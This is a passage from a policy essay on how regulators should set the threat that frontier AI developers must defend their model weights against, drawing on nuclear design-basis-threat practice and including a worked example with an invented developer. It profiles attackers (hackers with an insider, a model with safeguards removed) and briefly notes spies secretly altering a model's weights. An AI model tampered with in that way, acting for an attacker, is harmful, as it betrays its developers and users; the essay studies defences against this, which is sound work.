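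Fixed review dates make somebody look at the threat even when nothing has gone wrong, but they do not guarantee that the requirement will change. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) regularly reviewed its design basis threat (DBT) for power plants but had revised it only after actual attacks.

**Triggers** can work faster if they depend on a measured jump in what attackers could do rather than on a theft, since a developer may never learn that someone has copied its weights. OpenAI already has such a threshold, called "Critical". A model reaches it if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general instruction. OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra this rating when it launched the model in November, and AISI said its results supported the rating.

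OpenAI uses the threshold to decide how to handle its own models, but a regulator could also use it to reopen the requirement for every developer. Relying on an outside body's tests would be safer, because a developer that declares a threshold crossed may create expensive work for itself. Outside tests can also lag. A range that every new model beats cannot show how much stronger the next one is, and AISI needed five months to build Zero Energy.

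A trigger also has to lead to something companies can do quickly. Within days or weeks, they can change passwords and permissions, reduce the number of people with access, or lower the limit on outgoing data. The NRC's emergency orders of 2002 are a reasonable model, despite their imprecise wording, because plants could act on them while the full revision continued.

Buildings and chips need a different timetable. The six-month switch to SL5 that Thiergart and colleagues want to make possible would work only for a developer that had already prepared the buildings, hardware and staff. A company designing a data centre in 2026 should therefore plan for the attackers it expects in the early 2030s, when the building will still be in use. It may overestimate them and waste money, but underestimating them could leave it with a building it cannot fix.

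Some regulatory stability makes sense for these long-lived defences, and it is easier to promise when a defence depends little on the attacker's skill. A better hacker can find more flaws in software but cannot make a slow cable carry data faster. If the only connection out of the room where the weights are stored has a physical speed limit, copying a file of a given size through it will take as long in 2032 as in 2026. The regulator could keep that limit unchanged for years while revising the software requirements every few months.

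## Who should choose the attacker, and by what procedure?

A company can pass every security test and still lose its weights if whoever set the tests chose the wrong attacker. GAO noted that nuclear plants essentially design their security around the design basis threat (DBT), so their ability to stop a real attack depends on how closely that attack resembles the DBT. For model weights, the choice could fall to each company, an industry body, an independent regulator, an intelligence or defence agency, or the legislature.

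None of these bodies is good at every part of the job, so it makes sense to divide it. The legislature should decide what harm is unacceptable and who does what. Intelligence analysts should describe the attackers, and an independent regulator should decide which of those attackers a company must stop. The IAEA divides nuclear work in a similar way: the state defines the roles of the regulator, other authorities and operators.

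### How the candidates compare

The ratings here are rough, and a well-run body of any kind could beat them.

| Who chooses | Knowledge of attackers | Knowledge of the systems | Independence from those who pay | Speed | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each company | Good on attacks it has detected; poor on states | Best | None | Weeks | To its owners |
| Industry body | Pools its members' experience; little secret intelligence | Very good | Little | Months | To its members |
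| Independent regulator | Depends on intelligence agencies | Fair; must hire experts or ask companies | Good, if its funding is secure | Months to years | To the legislature, the courts and the public |
| Intelligence or defence agency | Best | Fair | Good, unless it pays for the defences itself | Fast in an emergency | Mostly in secret |
| Legislature | Second-hand | Poor | Mixed, since companies lobby it | Years | To voters |

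A company can act fastest, but it pays for the defenses against whichever attackers it decides to stop, and developers' commitments vary. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), some developers promise to secure their weights against crime syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public security commitments. Stelling and colleagues quote one developer's plan to make theft extremely difficult for non-state actors, "and eventually state-level actors", but the plan gives no date or measurable threshold. Mitch and colleagues add that a developer may have less reason to invest in security if it thinks its rivals aren't investing.

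An industry body could solve that last problem, because its members would all adopt the same requirement. But the members would have to pay to meet it, so the body would have to make it easy enough that companies would still join. The developer with the weakest security would have the least reason to join.

Intelligence agencies know the most about attackers, but choosing a requirement also means deciding how much a private company should spend and how much risk the public should bear. Intelligence can't settle either question. Good intelligence also doesn't guarantee a demanding requirement. The Department of Energy had an official estimate of the attackers but still told most of its sites to prepare for fewer, partly because it was paying for the guards.

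The legislature has the best claim to decide how much risk is acceptable, since voters can replace its members, but it is poorly suited to working out the details. In 2005 Congress left the NRC to define the attacker, giving it twelve factors to consider, and the final rule took another 19 months. If Congress wrote "ten hackers with $1 million" into a statute, that definition could stay in force long after better AI had made ten hackers far more dangerous.

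That leaves a regulator as the best body to make the final choice, though it depends on intelligence agencies and companies for different kinds of knowledge. Its independence also needs protecting. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress passed a law in 1974 creating the independent Nuclear Regulatory Commission. An AI regulator that also had to help American developers beat their rivals would face a similar conflict.

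### What happened in other industries

Mitch and colleagues studied how American industries get companies to follow security rules, and four of their findings are also relevant to who should set the requirement.

The payment card industry wrote its own detailed security standard after widespread fraud. Companies show compliance partly by having approved tools scan their networks. Independent researchers found that some of these tools missed known flaws, so companies with serious weaknesses sometimes received certificates. An industry body may therefore choose a sensible requirement but check compliance poorly.

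A 1965 blackout cut power to more than 30 million people and led power companies to set up a voluntary body for grid reliability. Some companies did not fully follow its standards, and the body itself asked for legal powers. Congress granted them in 2005, after the largest blackout in the grid's history. AI developers may not get such a visible warning, because a company can have its weights stolen without noticing.

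The Department of Homeland Security's programme for plants with dangerous chemicals set 18 goals and let each plant choose how to meet them. Reviewers found that the department had not updated its cyber security guidance for more than a decade. Congress then let the law authorising the programme expire in 2023, which ended enforcement. A government requirement therefore needs a fixed review date and a law that doesn't lapse by default.

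The government sets detailed rules for contractors that hold classified information, and one security manager told the researchers that the rules were easier to follow because they were unambiguous. But a firm can avoid them by turning down classified work. An AI developer that earns most of its money from consumers could do the same if federal contracts were the only pressure on it.

These cases can't show which body would choose best. Mitch and colleagues had little public data on how secure the companies in each industry were, and could not draw firm conclusions about which approach worked best. They also spoke to relatively few current employees of AI companies. There is better evidence that companies often fail to meet security requirements when nobody checks them. For example, the Pentagon let its contractors certify their own cyber security until a 2019 audit found that they did not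 consistently have the required controls, such as multifactor authentication.

### Four models for AI

Mitch and colleagues sketch four ways to organise the security of AI developers.

| Model | Who sets the requirement | Who must follow it | RAND level | Pressure to comply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government standards | A new agency in the Commerce Department | Developers of general-purpose models, in three tiers | Roughly SL3 to SL4 at the top | Fines, suspension of work, public naming |
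| Approval for federal use | The office that approves cloud services for federal agencies | Developers whose models those agencies use | SL1 to SL3, SL4 or SL5, depending on the data | Loss of federal business |
| Industry certification | A new consortium of developers | Developers that join | Not fixed | Loss of the certificate, bad publicity |
| Self-regulation with government help | Each company | Nobody | None | The market |

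The government-standards model is the strongest. Congress would give legal powers to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which runs voluntary evaluations of models. The President would appoint a board of five with the Senate's approval, like the five commissioners of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Fines for the worst failures would start at $10 million, with perhaps $5 million more for each day a failure continued, up to a limit such as 2 per cent of revenue.

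The board would place developers in tiers by how much computing they use for training. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts GPT-4 at about 2 × 10^25 operations, which would place it in the middle tier. Developers in the top tier, which starts at 10^26 operations, would need a plan to defend against states, along with regular audits and attack tests by government teams.

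Even for this tier, Mitch and colleagues aim for roughly SL3 to SL4. Their description of the model as defending against "nation-state threats" could easily obscure this. SL4 covers leading states' routine operations, but defending against their top-priority operations requires SL5.

SL5 appears only in the federal-use model, for systems that handle Secret and Top Secret data. A developer might therefore need SL5 for a model that analyses military intelligence, but only SL4 for a more capable commercial model whose theft would do more harm. This is partly because the federal-use model is mainly meant to prevent tampering. But a government would not set the levels this way if it chose which attackers developers must defend against by the harm those attackers could do.

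The difficulty of SL5 is still a good reason not to demand it immediately. *AI Security Priorities* calls securing weights against top-tier adversaries one of the hardest problems in AI security, and no developer is known to have reached even SL4. A regulator could set a later date for SL5 and require companies to start work now on the buildings and chips it needs.

The government model would also cost the industry most, and Mitch and colleagues warn that officials may lack the expertise to keep its rules up to date. An industry consortium might find cheaper measures that work as well. But the other three models let a careless developer stay out, so they are poor ways to protect the public from the theft of a dangerous model. Belfield suggests a stronger incentive than fines, letting only companies that accept oversight accumulate the chips needed for frontier training.

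The researchers focus on how to enforce a standard. A regulator would still need a procedure for choosing which attacker the standard should stop, and the NRC's experience in 2003 suggests a six-step procedure.

### Step 1: Analysts write the threat assessment before companies comment

A team from the intelligence agencies should write down who might try to steal weights, what those people can do and how confident the analysts are. The team should leave out the cost of defence and finish its assessment before any company sees a draft.

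This would avoid the doubts the NRC created in 2003 by consulting companies during the assessment. The NRC's own threat analysts and officials from other intelligence agencies told GAO they favoured keeping intelligence analysis separate from work such as collecting comments.

The best objection is that companies have information the analysts need early on. A developer sees the attempts to break into its own network. An analyst who doesn't understand how the company serves its models may worry about an impossible attack or miss an easy one. The IAEA accepts this point, and its guidance has operators contribute information to the assessment.

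Companies should therefore be able to submit facts to the analysts at the start, but not to negotiate over the draft. For example, a company could report that it detected 40 attempts to steal its engineers' passwords last year, but would have to wait until later to argue that defending against a bribed engineer would be excessive. Companies could still influence the analysts by choosing which facts to mention, though compulsory reports of serious attacks would make that harder.

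The analysts also depend on the intelligence that agencies collect. Mitch and colleagues suggest reviewing the framework that sets priorities for American intelligence collection, to make sure that threats to AI developers rank high enough. If agencies aren't looking for plots to steal weights, analysts may report few of them, and companies could mistake that for evidence of safety.

This sequence takes longer, but a deadline of about eight weeks would limit the delay. If the threat is urgent, the regulator can issue temporary orders first and follow the full procedure afterwards.

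### Step 2: Another office collects the costs

Once the assessment is finished, a separate office should ask companies what each defence would cost, how long it would take and what might make it impractical. It should also check their figures, which the NRC's staff did not do in 2003 when they passed on a summary of the industry's estimates.

Mitch and colleagues point out that American agencies already have to assess the costs of mandatory security rules before imposing them. The Department of Homeland Security did so for chemical plants, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does so for actions that affect its licensees' resources.

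The office will also hear arguments about the threat itself. It should send these to the analysts in writing, with the evidence. The analysts may revise their assessment, but the original should stay on file beside the new one.

Companies will mostly argue for a weaker requirement, so the office should also hear from someone with a security clearance whose job is to argue for a stronger one. This advocate might exaggerate the threat, just as companies may exaggerate the cost, but the decision-makers would at least hear both sides.

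If the offices are separate, the people estimating costs may misunderstand the attack and price the wrong defence. Analysts could answer their questions at minuted meetings, so long as the companies don't attend.

The comment period should be short. The IAEA gives its member states 120 days to review draft guidance. At the rate the UK's AI Security Institute estimated in February, the hacking tasks that AI can do would become about 80 per cent longer in 120 days, but only about 16 per cent longer in 30 days.

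### Step 3: Decision-makers use published criteria

The regulator's board should say in advance how it will decide whether companies must stop an attacker. It could ask four questions:

- How much harm could this attacker do with the weights, including harm to people outside the company?
- Can a company build a defence, and by when?
- Does the defence reduce the expected harm by more than it costs?
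- If companies don't have to stop this attacker, which government body has agreed to do it?

Answering the last question would prevent a company and the government from each leaving the same attacker to the other. An attacker that nobody can stop yet should go on a public list of gaps, with a review date.

The NRC's worry that criteria would restrict its commissioners' judgement has some merit here. A board that had written its criteria with human hackers in mind might have struggled when AI models began breaking into networks on their own. But GAO asked only for general criteria, which would leave the board free to judge each case, and the board could depart from them if it explained why.

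A more practical problem is that board members may not agree on criteria, as happened at the NRC. The legislature could avoid this by putting a default list in the law, which would apply until a majority of the board replaced it.

The law should also let the board consider cost openly, so that outsiders can check the sums.

### Step 4: The board records each departure from the analysts' advice

Whenever the board weakens, removes or adds an adversary characteristic, it should record what the analysts recommended, what it decided, which criterion it relied on, and what would change its mind, such as a cheaper defence or a confirmed attempt.

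One agreed reason for each change would tell companies more than the separate and differing votes that the NRC's commissioners wrote in 2003.

Written reasons also have drawbacks. They give companies and campaigners material for lawsuits, so lawyers may turn them into stock phrases. Analysts may also soften their advice if they expect the board to overrule them in writing. Requiring the board to give a number or a named piece of evidence with each reason could reduce the use of stock phrases. Softened advice is harder to prevent, though an outside auditor with clearances could compare the assessment with the intelligence behind it.

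### Step 5: The possible harm sets the grade

A company should have to stop stronger attackers if the theft of its model would do more harm. The NRC and the Department of Energy both follow this principle, though the department applied it badly at sites that held bomb material but no finished weapons. For AI, the strength of the attacker a developer must stop should depend on the worst thing a thief could plausibly do with the weights, not on how the developer uses or sells the model.

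Nobody knows exactly what a model can do until it exists. Belfield explains that governments use training compute as a proxy for a model's abilities because they often learn of those abilities only after training, when somebody may already have stolen the model. Compute is easy to measure in advance, and setting a threshold spares smaller developers.

It is a crude substitute, though, because a smaller model trained on data about viruses might be more dangerous than a larger one trained to write advertisements. A single top tier will also cover very different models over time. Belfield thought a training run of 2 × 10^29 operations might be possible by 2030. That is 2,000 times the top-tier threshold that Mitch and colleagues propose.

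The regulator could use compute to set a provisional grade before training starts, then raise or lower it once testers know what the model can do. Raising a grade should be quicker than lowering one, because a company can relax its security later but can't recover stolen weights.

Besides stealing a model, an attacker could secretly alter it to serve the attacker's interests, as Banerjee and Aarne (2026) warn in *AI Integrity*. A spy who wants to do this may not need to copy the weights out, so a limit on outgoing data would not help. If the regulator wants companies to stop such an attacker, it should describe this goal separately from theft.

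### Step 6: The details stay secret, but the public gets a version

The public version should give the attackers' rough number, budget, time and skill, the kinds of insider who might help them, and which attackers the government has agreed to handle. The secret version can add the methods of particular foreign intelligence services, the evidence for those methods, and any weaknesses that companies have not yet fixed.

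Thieves could read the public version and bring slightly more than it describes. This is a serious concern for a truck bomb, because an attacker who knows how heavy a bomb a barrier can withstand can build a heavier one. It is less serious for a hacking budget, because a gang that learns that companies must stop a $1 million operation doesn't learn which security flaws would let it in, or how far a particular company exceeds the requirement. RAND has already published such figures for five classes of attacker.

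A public version would also let more people take part. Researchers without clearances could argue that ten hackers are too few, or that the requirement omits the staff of an outside data centre. If the regulator thinks a figure would help attackers, it could publish a range and explain why it withheld the exact number.

### Which steps have evidence behind them

The main evidence for separating the analysts from the companies is the NRC's 2003 revision, in which GAO found an appearance of industry influence but no proof of it. The evidence for preserving the original assessment is stronger, because GAO needed the January draft to trace the changes.

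There is less evidence for published criteria. The NRC did not adopt the kind GAO wanted, so nobody can compare its decisions with and without them. The argument for them is that people decide more consistently when they have to answer the same questions each time.

Regulators have long graded security by potential harm, but using compute to predict the harm from a stolen model is a judgement call. The eight-week and 30-day deadlines, the official advocate and the amount of detail in the public version are also judgement calls. A regulator should try these choices and be willing to change them.

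### A worked example

Northmere is an invented developer. Testers have found that its new model could guide people with basic training through making a known biological weapon. It has 2,000 employees, of whom 60 can reach the weights, and it runs the model partly on rented machines. The regulator's draft describes this attacker:

> Up to ten experienced hackers work together for six months with a budget of $1 million. They have the best AI model that anyone can download, with its safeguards removed, and can find previously unknown software flaws. They can stay hidden in the network for 60 days. One insider, either an engineer with access to the weights or an administrator at a data centre Northmere uses, actively helps them. They want a complete copy of the weights and don't mind if Northmere discovers the theft afterwards. Northmere must stop them, whoever they work for.

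The draft includes one insider at a time because the analysts think a gang could recruit either person but probably not both. Northmere raises two objections.

Northmere objects that a bribed engineer is too unlikely, and that stopping one would cost $40 million a year. The office that collects comments separates the two claims. It sends Northmere's evidence about its vetting to the analysts, who lower their estimate of the yearly chance that a bribed engineer would succeed without further defences from 1 per cent to 0.8 per cent. They keep both figures on file.

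The office then checks the cost and finds that $15 million of it would pay for monitoring that Northmere needs anyway to stop outside hackers, so the extra cost is $25 million. Its technical staff estimate that the defence would cut the chance of theft to 0.2 per cent.

Suppose a theft would do $20 billion of harm on average, of which $2 billion would fall on Northmere. Reducing the annual chance of theft by 0.6 percentage points would save $120 million a year in total, but only $12 million of that would go to Northmere. Northmere's objection makes sense for its shareholders, but the board still keeps the engineer in the requirement. The board records that it would reconsider if the estimate of total harm fell below about $4.2 billion, because the defence would then cost more than it saved.

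The $20 billion figure is the weakest number here, and no procedure can make it reliable. But critics can see how much depends on it and argue for a different one.

**"We can't control another company's administrators."** Northmere explains that it would need chips that keep the weights encrypted while the model runs, and that its data centre won't have them for 18 months. This objection concerns feasibility, so the analysts keep the administrator in their assessment. The office asks the data centre and the chip maker, who confirm the delay but think they could equip one building within ten months.

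The board still requires Northmere to defend against the administrator, and gives it ten months to comply. Until then, Northmere may run this model only on its own machines, which the outside administrators cannot access. It will serve fewer customers and lose some revenue, which the office includes in its cost estimate.

Northmere might reply that it doesn't have enough machines of its own. The board could then allow a temporary exception for one rented site, with two people present whenever an administrator works on the machines. The board would publish the exception and its end date, without naming the site. One NRC commissioner proposed a similar exemption in 2003 for plants without enough land to keep a larger truck bomb away.
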